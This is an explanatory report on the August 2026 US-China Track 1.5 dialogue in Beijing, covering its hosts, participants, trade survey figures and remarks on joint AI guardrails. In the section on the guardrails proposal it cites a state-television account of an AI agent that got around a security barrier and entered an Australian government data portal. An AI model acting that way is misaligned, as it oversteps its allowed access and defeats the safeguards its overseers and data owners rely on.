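# The third US-China Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing, August 2026, and its discussion of AI cooperation

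## What is a Track 1.5 dialogue, and who runs this one?

The third US-China Track 1.5 dialogue took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026. About 40 Chinese and American participants discussed political trust, trade, health, food security and artificial intelligence (AI), a month before China's president, Xi Jinping, paid a state visit to Washington. The hosts were the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, which handles the Party's relations with foreign parties and organisations, and the Asia Society, a New York non-profit.

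The meeting could not commit either government to anything. It is still notable because American and Chinese firms build nearly all of the most capable AI models, and people with access to both governments discussed how the two countries might cooperate on AI shortly before their presidents met.

Most of the public record comes from the Chinese side. The basic English account is *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026), a readout (an official summary of a meeting, written by one of the parties) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Much of the rest comes from other Chinese state media, which report agreement far more readily than dispute.

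### The three tracks

Diplomats number their channels by how much authority the participants have. Track 1 is formal diplomacy between governments, in which officials speak for their state and can bind it, or at least make an offer that the other side will note. Track 2 is talks between private people, such as scholars and former officials, who have no authority to negotiate. In Track 1.5, serving officials take part alongside private people, but the talks are unofficial and nothing said in them commits a government. Cai makes the same distinctions in *Chinese Communist Party's diplomatic arm in 'candid and constructive' meeting*, a South China Morning Post report on the first session.

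Suppose an official in a Chinese ministry thinks the two countries should compare how they test AI models for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Other ministries would have to clear the proposal before the official could raise it at a Track 1 meeting, and the Americans could then accept it, leak it or ask for something in return. At a Track 1.5 meeting, the official can suggest it as a personal idea, hear from an American specialist that half of it is impractical, and report back, all without the Chinese government having proposed anything. A retired official at a Track 2 meeting could describe the same plan in more detail and more candidly, but the Americans would have to guess whether any ministry would consider it.

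*Urgent, key issues discussed in Dialogue* (Zhou, 2024), a China Daily article, quotes Zhang Tengjun of the China Institute of International Studies as saying that policymakers can use the format to pass on authoritative information while sharing views in an unofficial setting. Xinhua's Chinese-language feature on the August meeting, *中美1.5轨对话聚焦“建设性战略稳定”* (2026), credits the series with combining free exchange and influence on policy. It says participants pass their observations and suggestions to the two countries' official diplomats "for reference", which fairly describes the limit of their influence.

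Less official talks can still produce joint written recommendations. In a Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy, American and Chinese former officials and experts discussed semiconductors, AI and mobile networks off the record. They then agreed on recommendations to both governments, which the National Committee on United States-China Relations published (NCUSCR, 2025). The public record of the Beijing series consists of readouts and press reports and includes no joint text of that kind.

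In practice, people apply the labels loosely. The Aspen Institute's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue 2023* classes a dialogue as Track 2 even though the Aspen Strategy Group, an American policy forum, held it with the Party School of the Central Committee, a Chinese Communist Party institution. Cai uses "Track 1.5" for a meeting between the president of a Chinese friendship association and a former majority leader of the California State Senate.

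The officials at the August 2026 dialogue in Beijing may all have been Chinese. Xinhua's list of those present includes personnel from Chinese government departments and local governments, but it describes the Americans only as "strategic and business community figures" and names no serving American official. If the list is complete, the Americans could have taken a Chinese official's idea back to Washington, but none could have said with authority how the US government would respond.

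### The International Department

China has both state and Party foreign-policy institutions, and the Party's rank higher, as Cunningham (2025) explains in *China's Foreign Affairs Apparatus Grapples with Succession Challenges*. The Foreign Ministry is a state body, much larger than its Party counterparts, with 279 embassies and consulates, and it mainly carries out policy. The Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs, is chiefly responsible for making policy. The foreign minister is subordinate to the director of the commission's office, and the International Department reports to the same office. The Department therefore does not work for the Foreign Ministry, and it can pass what it learns from American visitors to the Party leadership by a separate route. The two routes are less separate at the top, because Wang Yi is both director of the office and foreign minister.

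The Department, which many writers call the International Liaison Department, traditionally managed ties with other socialist countries, above all North Korea. The United States doesn't fit that role well because it has no ruling communist party, but the Department had set up channels with Americans before this one. It organized a series of talks with American political parties that had reached its thirteenth round by May 2023, according to Xinhua's *China, US hold 13th political party leaders dialogue* (2023). It has maintained other channels since. On 12 November 2026 its head addressed a separate US-China Political Dialogue in Beijing, which Beijing Review's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) describes in much the same language as the August readout.

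Much of this activity dates from the tenure of Liu Jianchao, who led the Department when the Track 1.5 series began. He travelled so widely that one American think tank called him a "shadow foreign minister", and many observers expected him to get the post. He then disappeared from public view, and sources told Reuters that the authorities had detained him after he returned from a work trip that ended on 30 July 2025. The authorities had given no public explanation by that November, when Cunningham judged that Liu's career was over and listed a disciplinary case and a political manoeuvre as plausible causes.

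His successor, Liu Haixing, took over on 30 September 2025, which Reuters called unexpected. Liu entered the Foreign Ministry in 1985, ran its European department and rose to assistant foreign minister (Zhao 2025, *Liu Haixing named head of International Department*). He came to the Department from a senior post in the office of the Party's National Security Commission, which Xi also chairs. He has never been an ambassador or a vice foreign minister, but Cunningham considers him the most likely candidate to succeed Wang Yi as China's top diplomat in 2027, partly because few others have the rank and partly because Xi is widely thought to trust him. The Americans who came in August were therefore talking to someone who may soon have much more influence than the head of a party-liaison office usually does. The Party's critics dispute whether it is a suitable host for unofficial talks.

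### The Asia Society

The Asia Society dates from 1956. John D. Rockefeller III founded it with a vision of a common future for America and the countries of Asia after decades of war, according to a notice on Kevin Rudd's website, *Kevin Rudd at Asia Society, Northern California* (2026). It now works in 16 locations and runs museums, arts programmes and a think tank, the Asia Society Policy Institute. In the announcement of its change of president, Asia Society (2026) describes itself as a nonpartisan non-profit that studies developments across the Asia-Pacific and builds ties between Asians, Americans and others, from ordinary citizens to heads of institutions. It has no mandate to speak for the US government. Neither the Society's statements on the dialogue nor the Chinese readouts identify who pays for the sessions, which would help readers judge how independent each side's guests are.

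John L. Thornton, who co-chairs the Society's board of trustees with Chan Heng Chee, attended the second session in 2024 and returned in 2026 to lead the American delegation, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout *Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with Co-Chair of Board of Trustees* (2026) shows. The readout also lists Kevin Rudd as the Society's president and as present at the delegation's meeting with the ministry.

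Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia, speaks Mandarin and has written two books on China and its relations with the United States. Asia Society's *The Honorable Kevin Rudd* dates his first term as president from January 2021 to March 2023, so he left seven months before the first session. He then spent three years as Australia's ambassador in Washington and returned to the Society on 31 March 2026. The August meeting was the first numbered session held during either of his terms.

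### The sessions of 2023 and 2024

The series began by video link in October 2023. Cai dates the first session to a Thursday, which was the 19th. ICAS (2023), a bulletin from the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the 20th, perhaps because Xinhua's report came out that day. Relations were just starting to recover. High-level contact had largely stopped after the United States shot down an alleged Chinese spy balloon in February, and Xi was to meet President Joe Biden in San Francisco in November. Cai notes that Xinhua reported, "without elaborating", that the two sides had discussed how to improve communication and cooperation and how to manage conflicts. Cai's report gives no theme for the session and doesn't mention AI.

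An in-person meeting followed in New York on 8 January 2024, when Liu Jianchao brought a delegation of Party and government officials to a closed-door roundtable. Asia Society (2024) called it part of the same Track 1.5 initiative, although it is not one of the numbered sessions. It is one of the few meetings in the series with both an American and a Chinese account. The Society listed technology among the subjects. The Chinese account, as relayed in South China Morning Post's *Chinese diplomat Liu Jianchao pledges stronger ties with US*, focused on the consensus between the two presidents and on economic cooperation.

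AI first appears by name in the second session, which about 30 people attended in Beijing on 13 June 2024. The session had a broad theme, "sharing perspectives and finding solutions on key and urgent issues". Xinhua's readout, *The second China-U.S. Track 1.5 Dialogue calls for stable relations through cooperation*, says that the two sides should deepen cooperation in the economy, trade, climate change, health and AI. It does not specify what they would do about AI or how much they discussed it. The two governments had already held their first talks on AI by then. Zhang told Zhou that climate, health and AI were "less politically sensitive" than other matters, although Washington was already restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

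The third session came more than 26 months later. The readouts do not explain the gap, but both hosts changed leaders during it, and Donald Trump returned to the White House and fought a tariff war with Beijing. Any of these could have delayed a meeting. Zhang had said in 2024 that the dialogue was especially useful when official communication was not going smoothly, but the timing of the sessions counts against this. None took place during the worst stretch of the trade conflict, in 2025, and all three numbered sessions fell in periods when the two governments were already repairing relations. The dialogue therefore seems to supplement official diplomacy more than it substitutes for it.

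Chinese state television has also claimed that earlier meetings yielded "a range of concrete proposals", a line repeated in Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026). Neither that article nor the readout of the 2024 session lists any of these proposals. Between 2024 and 2026, food security joined the list of subjects, and climate change dropped out of Xinhua's summary.

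### "Constructive strategic stability"

The theme of the third session was "Constructive Strategic Stability - Practical China-US Cooperation in the New Era", according to *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026). "Constructive Strategic Stability" comes from the new description of the relationship that the two presidents adopted when Trump visited Beijing for the May 2026 summit.

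In nuclear strategy, "strategic stability" traditionally means that neither of two powers could gain by striking first, because the other could still retaliate. The new phrase extends the idea well beyond weapons. According to a commentary on the website of Fudan University in Shanghai, Soviet-American stability rested on the capacity for mutual destruction, while this version is supposed to rest on wider common interests and managed competition.

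Beijing has defined the phrase at length. In the readout of the talks on 14 May, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi gives it four parts:

- "positive" stability, with cooperation as the mainstay;
- "healthy" stability, with competition inside proper limits;
- "constant" stability, with differences that both sides can manage;
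- "lasting" stability, with peace that both sides can expect.

A day later, Wang Yi attached conditions, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). He said both countries must abide by their three joint communiqués, the founding documents of the relationship, and respect each other's political systems, "core interests" and right to development. Of its core interests, Beijing presses Taiwan hardest. The right to development matters for AI because Beijing has invoked it against American export controls, the legal limits on selling technology such as advanced chips abroad.

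Washington has said much less. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) states that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", but does not elaborate. Most of the document concerns aircraft, farm goods, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment. The best guide to the American meaning is probably Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was already using the phrase "strategic stability" in February. In IANS's *Rubio says US-China ties at 'strategic stability', flags supply chain risks*, he says both countries had concluded that an all-out trade war would deeply damage them both. After the summit he added, in remarks reported in The Star's *Rubio says US and China must keep talking despite deep differences* (2026), that the United States still wanted to rely less on any single country for goods from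 weapons systems to pharmaceuticals. Stability in this sense is a truce that lets both sides keep reducing their exposure to each other, which is hard to reconcile with Wang's picture of two economies that cannot prosper apart.

Analysts disagree about who gained from the wording. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* says the White House took up Xi's phrase and was reacting to his framing. That seems right for the full phrase, though Rubio's remarks in February show that half of it was already in American use. Zhou Bo, a senior fellow at Tsinghua University quoted in Li's *The only way forward* (2026), took it as the first official American acceptance of "stable parity" with China. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, argues that the ambiguity suited both governments because Washington wanted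 economic calm and Beijing wanted political caution. Liu also points out that the White House fact sheet left out Taiwan. Zack Cooper, in *A False Sense of U.S.-China Security*, rejects the label and thinks the summit lowered the short-term risk of war over Taiwan but made later stability less likely.

The phrase was still ambiguous at the August meeting. According to Feng, Liu Haixing's speech went through the four parts of Xi's definition in order, so he presented the theme in its Chinese sense. An American participant could still endorse it and mean no more than what was in the White House fact sheet. In China Daily's *Dialogue seeks tangible results in Sino-US ties* (2026), Thornton says that the test is what the new description will mean in practice and whether it can produce results. AI was an odd subject for that test, because it was in neither Xi's May list of fields for cooperation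 nor the fact sheet.

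## What happened in Beijing on 24 and 25 August 2026?

On Monday 24 August, the day before the dialogue, the American delegates met Wang Huning. He sits on the Standing Committee of the Political Bureau, the Party's highest leadership body, and chairs the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body. John Thornton and his delegation also met Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, that day.

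### The meetings of 24 August

Wang Huning told the delegates that China was ready to carry out "fully and faithfully" what the two presidents had agreed in May, according to Xinhua's *Wang Huning meets US delegates attending third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue* (2026). He also asked for "correct mutual understanding" and for respect for each other's core interests, which Wang Yi had made a condition of stability in May. In Xinhua's account, the Americans replied that the rapport between Xi and Trump was the most valuable part of the relationship. They wanted more corporate cooperation and more exchanges between ordinary people, and mentioned AI as a risk to guard against. The account of their reply does not mention core interests.

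Xinhua attributes all of this to "the US side" and names no speaker. No one known to have been in the delegation could have stated a government position, although the label makes the reply sound like one. It is safer to assume that one or more private Americans endorsed the presidents' phrase and that a Chinese reporter summarised their words.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a three-sentence account of the other meeting. It reported that Ma and the delegation exchanged views on relations and on cooperation in various fields, and that Kevin Rudd attended. No other published account mentions Rudd being in Beijing that week. As the Society's president, he may well have attended the dialogue the next day, but no report of it mentions him.

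Wang, a member of the Standing Committee, had no obligation to receive a non-profit's delegation, so the meeting suggests the leadership wanted the visit to go well. *Weekly China Insight* (2026), published by the consultancy Kreab, similarly describes the week's official and semi-official contacts as an effort by both sides to secure the September summit.

### The people in the room

The dialogue followed on Tuesday 25 August, with about 40 participants. Xinhua's later feature mentions representatives of culture and sport as well as the officials, scholars and business figures in the readout. Xinhua describes the participants as "Chinese and foreign" in its Chinese readout and "Chinese and U.S." in the English version. "Chinese and foreign" may just be a stock expression, though it would also cover Rudd, who is Australian.

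Chinese state media identified ten participants between them.

| Participant | Post | Subject of reported remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Liu Haixing | Head of the International Department | Keynote speech |
| Chen Dongxiao | President, Shanghai Institutes for International Studies | Obstacles to exchange |
| Sun Qiang | Deputy director of a health development research centre under China's National Health Commission | Health |
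| Gong Tianpeng | Resident composer, Shanghai Philharmonic Orchestra | Music |
| Yang Yang | Member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference's national committee; vice-president of an association for exchanges between civic organisations | Sport |
| John L. Thornton | Co-chair of the Asia Society's board of trustees | Visible results |
| Christopher Nixon Cox | Board member, Richard Nixon Foundation; grandson of President Nixon | The two leaders, AI, food security |
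| Craig Allen | Non-resident senior fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis; former president of the US-China Business Council | Decoupling |
| Sean Stein | President, US-China Business Council | American companies in China |
| 谷民德 (Gu Minde) | Non-resident fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis | AI safety |

The reports do not give an English name for Gu Minde.

Four of the five named American participants come from two organisations. Thornton, Allen and Gu hold posts at the Asia Society. Stein runs the US-China Business Council, an association of around 270 American companies that do business with China, which Allen used to run. Cox is from neither organisation. People in such posts generally want US-China relations to improve, and none of the five is a prominent advocate of tighter restrictions on China. Some 30 participants remain unidentified, so the full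 group may have held a wider range of views.

The reports also give little information about the Chinese officials who attended. Liu holds a Party post, and Sun works for a research centre attached to a ministry-level commission. The reports do not identify the participants from government departments or the departments that sent them.

### Liu Haixing's speech

The International Department posted a summary of the speech on WeChat, and Feng gives the fullest English version. Liu said the two countries had recently followed their presidents' direction, taken practical steps to strengthen communication and "achieved notable results". Feng's version does not list the results.

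Much of what followed repeated Xi's four-part definition of stability. Gao Fei, president of China Foreign Affairs University, set out the same four parts in an essay published that morning, *以建设性战略稳定构建新时代中美关系* (高, 2026). Because a senior Party official and the head of the foreign ministry's university used the same formula on the same day, the wording is evidence of the official line, but little evidence of what Liu himself thinks or how far he would compromise.

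Liu then proposed three paths for cooperation. One was to base relations on mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and mutual benefit, and so escape the "Thucydides Trap", a term popularised by the American political scientist Graham Allison for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace an established one. Another was for the two countries to meet their responsibilities as major powers and address global challenges together. The third was to expand exchanges in trade, public health, agriculture, tourism and law enforcement, and between the two countries' peoples and local governments.

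Unlike the list in the readout of the whole meeting, Liu's last list includes law enforcement and tourism but not AI. Both lists give only headings. Law enforcement, for example, could mean anything from the drug trade to online fraud, and it is not clear from the reports which Liu had in mind.

He argued against zero-sum thinking, in which one side's gain must be the other's loss, largely on economic grounds. China Daily reports him as saying that a zero-sum approach would distort market rules, disrupt global industrial cooperation and undermine market confidence. His reasoning seems to be that a government that counts a rival's gains as its own losses will accept some damage to itself to limit those gains, and that this harms companies in both countries and elsewhere. He also asked both sides to manage their differences through "clear policy signals".

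Liu accepted that major countries compete, but he said competition should not define the whole relationship and should be a healthy race, not a "life-or-death gladiatorial contest". Xi used the same comparison at the White House on 24 September. The next day, the columnist Chen Lihao explained in Caixin's *从“赛跑”和“角斗”说开去* (2026) that runners watch the finishing line and go faster against a strong rival, while gladiators watch each other and one wins only if the other falls.

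The race metaphor doesn't settle the disputes between the two governments. Washington defends its limits on advanced chips as protection of its own security, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back. In the metaphor's terms, they disagree about whether one runner has tripped the other. None of the reports describes Liu saying which policies would break the rules of a race, so each government could accept the metaphor without changing its policies.

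### Trade and the business survey

Allen gave the bluntest warning on trade, saying that decoupling, the deliberate separation of the US and Chinese economies, would "make us both poorer" and that neither side could afford it. He called the two economies the world's engines of growth and thought open trade and investment were critical to what the presidents wanted to achieve.

Some decoupling had already happened. Direct goods trade between the two countries fell in 2025 to its lowest level since 2009, and American goods exports to China dropped by $36.9 billion, or 26%, according to the US-China Business Council's annual survey of its members, *Member Survey 2026* (Sullivan, 2026). Both governments had evidently been willing to accept that much decoupling. Allen's warning is more convincing about full separation than about the partial separation under way.

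"Think of China not as a market but as a platform," Stein said. He meant that, besides customers, American companies gain technology, partnerships and experience in China that help shape products and business processes they then use in other countries.

His council's survey partly supports his view. The council asked companies how their presence in China makes them more competitive globally, and 137 answered. Almost half (49%) said that lessons learned in China carry over to other markets, 45% that they gain insight into future competitors, and 37% that research and development in China contributes to their global products. These answers fit the idea of China as a platform. However, the most common answer, at 55%, was economies of scale from access to the Chinese market, which suggests that many of these companies still value China as a market.

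State media drew on the same survey for a headline number and arrived at two. China Daily reported that 95% of respondents saw their China operations as at least somewhat important to staying competitive globally. Xinhua put the share at 80%. Both figures are correct, and they come from a single question with 141 answers:

- 80% of respondents answered "very important" or "important", which is Xinhua's figure;
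- another 15% answered "somewhat important", which brings the total to China Daily's 95%.

The 80% figure is more informative, because "somewhat important" is a weak endorsement and because the 80% can be compared with 66% the year before. Neither figure represents American business in general, since the respondents belong to an association for companies that do business with China, and companies that have left the country or never went there are unlikely to be members. The survey also closed before the May summit, so the new description of the relationship cannot have contributed to the rise from 66%.

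Neither outlet quotes the rest of the survey, which is much less positive. Tariffs affected 72% of respondents, and only half planned to invest in China this year. Sullivan concludes that the business environment for foreign companies there is not improving, because state support and preferential procurement for Chinese companies erode the gains from formal market opening.

These findings also complicate Liu's case against zero-sum policy, because they show that both governments have disrupted the industrial cooperation he wanted to protect. They support him on American restrictions, since nearly half of respondents had felt the effects of US export controls and sanctions, and 61% of those who described the effects had lost sales to Chinese competitors. But over a third had felt the effects of Chinese ones, and roughly three quarters of the 38 companies that answered a question about rare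 earths and other critical minerals were looking for suppliers outside China.

Stein has made the same complaint about Chinese policy elsewhere. In the US-China Business Council's announcement of its *USCBC Member Survey* results, he sees a chance of progress beyond tariff cuts, "but only if the conversation includes structural issues in China's economy and industrial policy". His remarks in China Daily and Xinhua don't include this complaint. He may have made it at the dialogue, in which case the reporters left it out.

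The accounts of the dialogue do not mention the trade truce between the two governments, which was due to expire in November, or that week's disputes over tariffs and sanctions. On 27 August, two days after the dialogue, China's commerce ministry objected to an additional 7.5% tariff that Washington was considering after an investigation into alleged Chinese overcapacity. Kreab notes that the United States also imposed new sanctions that week on Chinese entities linked to Iran.

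### Health, culture and visible results

Sun Qiang argued that health is the best place to start cooperating. He told Xinhua that all the participants agreed it is a field of "low sensitivity and high return", and he thought success there could lead to cooperation in other fields. The idea is that working together on health carries little political risk at home and brings visible benefits, which should make the next agreement easier to reach.

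This view has some merit, but the meeting provided little evidence for it. Sun is the only source for the general agreement, and the reports quote no American on health and mention no disease, institution or project. The field is also more exposed to the wider conflict than his phrase implies. In the business council's survey, 38% of life-science companies said that Chinese export controls and sanctions had affected them. The coverage has even less on food security, which appears without any detail in the readouts and in Cox's list of subjects on which the two countries should look for common ground.

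The remarks on culture and sport were warmer. Gong Tianpeng described how Chinese and American orchestras had jointly performed a symphonic work based on Peking opera, and said that exchange depends on respect for difference. Yang Yang saw room for joint work in the sports industry and public fitness, and said the participants' shared wish to maintain cooperation had given her confidence.

Chen Dongxiao came closest to publicly admitting difficulty. He said that turning consensus into results would not happen overnight, because exchanges between the two countries still face obstacles and both sides need to put in more effort. Xinhua's feature does not specify the obstacles. They could be visas, export controls, mutual suspicion or something else, and each would need a different remedy.

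The Americans put most of their hope in the two presidents. Thornton called Xi and Trump historic figures whose good personal relationship was highly unusual, and he wanted its benefits to be "concrete and seen by the people" in both countries. Cox called the leaders' relationship "the most important thing" and said his grandfather's 1972 visit to China showed that nothing happens without courage. This emphasis was natural a month before a summit, but the relationship is a fragile basis for a policy that Beijing describes as guidance for three years and beyond, because it depends on both men staying in office and on good terms.

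Thornton demanded results that ordinary people can see. That is useful as a standard because readers can check it later, but the dialogue did not meet it. Thornton said he was optimistic about progress, but neither he nor anyone else in the published accounts named a result that would meet the standard.

### What was published

The first reports came out before the discussions could have finished. At 12:33 on Tuesday, Global Times, citing state television, reported that participants "will hold discussions" on political trust, trade, AI and technology. By late evening Feng, also citing state television, listed the same subjects in the past tense. The participants probably discussed these subjects, but the list does not show how long they spent on each or whether they agreed.

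Xinhua's Chinese readout appeared at six that evening and its English one shortly before midnight. China Daily's article followed within the hour, and Xinhua's feature two days later. The article and the feature contain nearly all the quotations from individuals. They agree closely on what Thornton, Cox, Allen and Stein said, so the quotations are probably accurate. It is less clear whether the speakers made these remarks in the session or to reporters afterwards.

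According to the feature, many speakers ran over their time. It also reports that people at the meeting valued the visitors because the Chinese side could learn what currently worried the Americans, and the Americans could carry Chinese concerns home. The official description, "candid, in-depth and constructive", is less informative about the mood. Diplomats often use "candid" to hint at disagreement, but Feng applies the same phrase to the 2024 session as well.

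Coverage from outside China adds little independent evidence. *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), a summary by the regulatory news service MLex, cites Chinese state television. Kreab's digest presents the American praise for the presidents' rapport as part of the dialogue, but Xinhua had reported it from the meeting with Wang Huning the day before.

Feng's article places remarks that two scholars, Zhou Mi and Wang Yiwei, made to Global Times among its paragraphs on Liu's speech, so readers can also easily mistake commentary for proceedings. Nothing indicates that either scholar attended. The article's most specific proposal, for regular mechanisms on climate change, public health, food security and AI safety, came from Wang, not from the dialogue.

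No joint statement, full list of participants or transcript has come to light, nor has any account by the Asia Society or an American participant. The Asia Society published its own account of the January 2024 roundtable, so one of this dialogue may still appear. For now, the only known record of what the Americans said is the quotations that Chinese state media chose to print, which contain no criticism of Chinese policy.

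## What was said there about artificial intelligence?

The published remarks on AI from the two days in Beijing consist of two quoted sentences, some paraphrase and a few mentions in lists. Two scholars from outside the dialogue also commented to Global Times.

| Setting | Speaker | Remark on AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting with Wang Huning, 24 August | "The US side", unnamed | Both countries should guard against risks such as those from AI | Xinhua |
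| Agenda, 25 August | State television | Participants will "explore cooperation in artificial intelligence, science and technology" | Global Times |
| Readout of the dialogue, 25 August | Both sides | AI is among the fields for "exchanges and cooperation" | Xinhua |
| At or around the dialogue | Christopher Nixon Cox | The two countries can agree on much about AI, such as keeping it from harming children | China Daily |
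| At or around the dialogue | Gu Minde (谷民德) | The two countries should build joint guardrails and defences against misuse | Xinhua |
| Comment to the press, 25 August | Zhou Mi | Talks on AI could reveal shared interests and prepare later work | Feng |
| Comment to the press, 25 August | Wang Yiwei | The two countries should set up regular mechanisms on AI safety and other global issues | Feng |

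It is unclear how large a part AI played in the dialogue. Xinhua described AI safety as one of the main subjects in its feature of 27 August. In the readout two days earlier, AI was fifth in a list of six fields, between health care and food security. Both accounts could be accurate, because a readout lists a topic in the same few words whether it was discussed at length or only mentioned, but the feature is the only source for the claim that AI was prominent.

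Cox and Gu both came with the American delegation. No Chinese participant is on record about AI. Chinese reporters may have preferred to quote foreigners on a subject where Beijing wants foreign agreement. Chinese officials may also have been saving the subject for the government talks on AI that the two presidents had agreed to in May.

### The proposal for joint guardrails

Gu made the only proposal on AI that any report attributes to a participant. In Xinhua's paraphrase, Gu said that the misuse of AI creates global risks, so the United States and China should set up safety guardrails together and build shared defences. Xinhua then quotes Gu as saying that each country has its own strengths in this area, and that only cooperation will benefit both of them and the world. It doesn't report which strengths Gu meant. Neither China Daily nor Global Times mentions the proposal, so the only account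 of it is Xinhua's two sentences in Chinese.

AI developers call the limits they place on what a model will do "guardrails". A company can train its model to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent, filter its answers and close the accounts of people who keep asking. Defences protect potential victims when someone gets past those limits. Software companies can repair flaws before attackers find them, and biological laboratories can tighten their physical security. Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks laboratory security has to improve worldwide and that the United States and China must lay the foundation.

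Shared defences would probably be easier to arrange than shared guardrails. One government can warn another about an attack without discussing its own companies' models. To build guardrails together, American and Chinese developers would have to compare which requests their models refuse and how often the refusals fail. Describing a safeguard in detail helps people get around it. Xinhua's summary is too short to show whether Gu wanted that kind of exchange or only a common standard.

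"Misuse" also covers only some of the dangers. It normally means the deliberate use of AI to do harm, which leaves out accidents and systems that go beyond their instructions. CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a state television report, describes a case from June in which an AI agent built by the American company OpenAI was collecting Australian health data. When a security barrier stopped the agent, it got around the barrier and entered a government data portal. By that account, nobody had set out to attack Australia. Better guardrails might have prevented the intrusion, but a plan that covered only misuse would not obviously apply to it.

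Gu's reference to global risks suggests misuse by criminals or terrorists, not by either government. The proposal makes most sense on that reading, since two governments can hardly build a joint defence against each other. But when the two governments first met to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, American officials raised concerns about China's own "misuse of AI", according to SecurityWeek's *In First AI Dialogue, US Cites ‘Misuse’ of AI by China*.

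Xinhua reported that *AI anquan* was a main subject, but the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so the discussion could have been about hacking and weapons as much as about faulty models. The term alone is not evidence that anyone in Beijing discussed the fear that people will lose control of AI, which some English readers associate with "AI safety".

### Protecting children

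"There are many things with AI that we can agree on," Cox told the dialogue or its reporters, citing the need to keep AI from harming children. China Daily does not report what harm he meant, which could be, for example, chatbots that encourage self-harm or AI-generated sexual images. Xinhua's version of his remarks does not mention children and only lists AI, along with food security and trade, as a field where the two countries should look for more common ground.

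Cox's example is easy to agree on, because no government wants AI to hurt children and measures to prevent it reveal little about military or industrial strength. But each country can do most of this work alone, by regulating the companies that serve its own children. The dangers Gu raised give the two governments a better reason to work together. A criminal could use one country's model to plan an attack on a hospital in the other, so each country depends partly on the other's safeguards.

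### Developing AI and limiting its harm

According to Xinhua, the American visitors agreed the day before the dialogue that both countries should "guard against risks such as those posed by artificial intelligence". Wang Huning's reported remarks to them don't mention AI, so either the Americans brought it up or they were responding to something Xinhua left out. In the readout of the dialogue itself, both sides call for "exchanges and cooperation" in AI. These phrases can refer to quite different activities.

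Cooperation on AI can mean developing it together or limiting its harm. For example, an American company and a Chinese one might train a model together to read medical scans. Data, code, engineers and perhaps chips would cross the border, and each company would end up with a better product and staff who know how to build the next one. To limit harm, the two governments might warn each other about a trick that criminals use to get past a model's refusals, which would make both countries safer without giving either a more capable model.

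Many projects fall between the two. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon also shows the tester how capable the model is. This is part of the appeal for some Americans. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports former officials' argument that safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to be guarded even in talks limited to risk.

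Helping China develop AI would work against US export controls. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) therefore recommends a modest exchange of technical best practices. The agenda covers cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, but excludes export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. This way, the United States could gain some safety without lifting any of its restrictions.

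The same feature makes that arrangement less attractive to Beijing, which would be helping to reduce a shared danger while the limits on its access to chips stayed in place. Beijing might also suspect that Washington would use safety to justify more limits. In *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, cites a Chinese state-media article that accuses the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, and adds that Washington is unsure of China's aims. The same dispute came up at the Geneva meeting, where the Chinese delegation objected to American "restrictions and pressure" on AI, SecurityWeek reported.

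Chinese institutions often handle the problem by naming both kinds of cooperation in one phrase. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says the two countries should work together on "the development and governance" of AI. An American who wants to talk only about governance can accept the phrase, but a Chinese counterpart can then fairly ask about development.

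Some Chinese specialists would nevertheless settle for a narrower agenda. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, objects to Washington's talk of "winning the AI race" but considers AI one of the few areas where the two countries can still cooperate meaningfully. Xiao wrote the essay for *Foreign Policy*, and the centre republished it in Chinese nine days after the Beijing dialogue. Xiao accepts that talks will not end strategic competition but thinks they could help the two countries manage shared risks, build technical confidence and keep their rivalry over AI from causing a crisis. This is fairly close to what MacCarthy and Schonander want, although Xiao does not rule subjects out as they do.

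The August wordings are only thin evidence of a split in which the Americans talked about danger and the Chinese about development. Both phrases come from Xinhua, and the American one is a reporter's summary. "Exchanges and cooperation" is a stock expression that covers six fields at once in the readout, and an exchange about risks would fit under it. Xinhua's feature uses both framings, since it mentions the potential for cooperation in AI and health a few paragraphs before it calls AI safety a main subject. The agenda from state television leans furthest towards development, because it pairs AI with science and technology, but it predates the discussion.

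The evidence for the American side of the contrast is somewhat stronger. When Gu and Cox gave any detail, they spoke of harms, and no American on record called for the two countries to develop AI together. But the ambiguity remained a month later, when, according to CCTV, the two governments agreed to discuss both the "risks and benefits" of AI.

### Liu's list and the outside comment

AI isn't in the list of fields that Feng's summary attributes to Liu Haixing, and China Daily's summary of the speech doesn't mention it either. This could mean that Liu, the Party official in charge, was less interested in AI than his guests were, but his call to address global challenges together could easily have included it. Only the full text would show whether he left it out.

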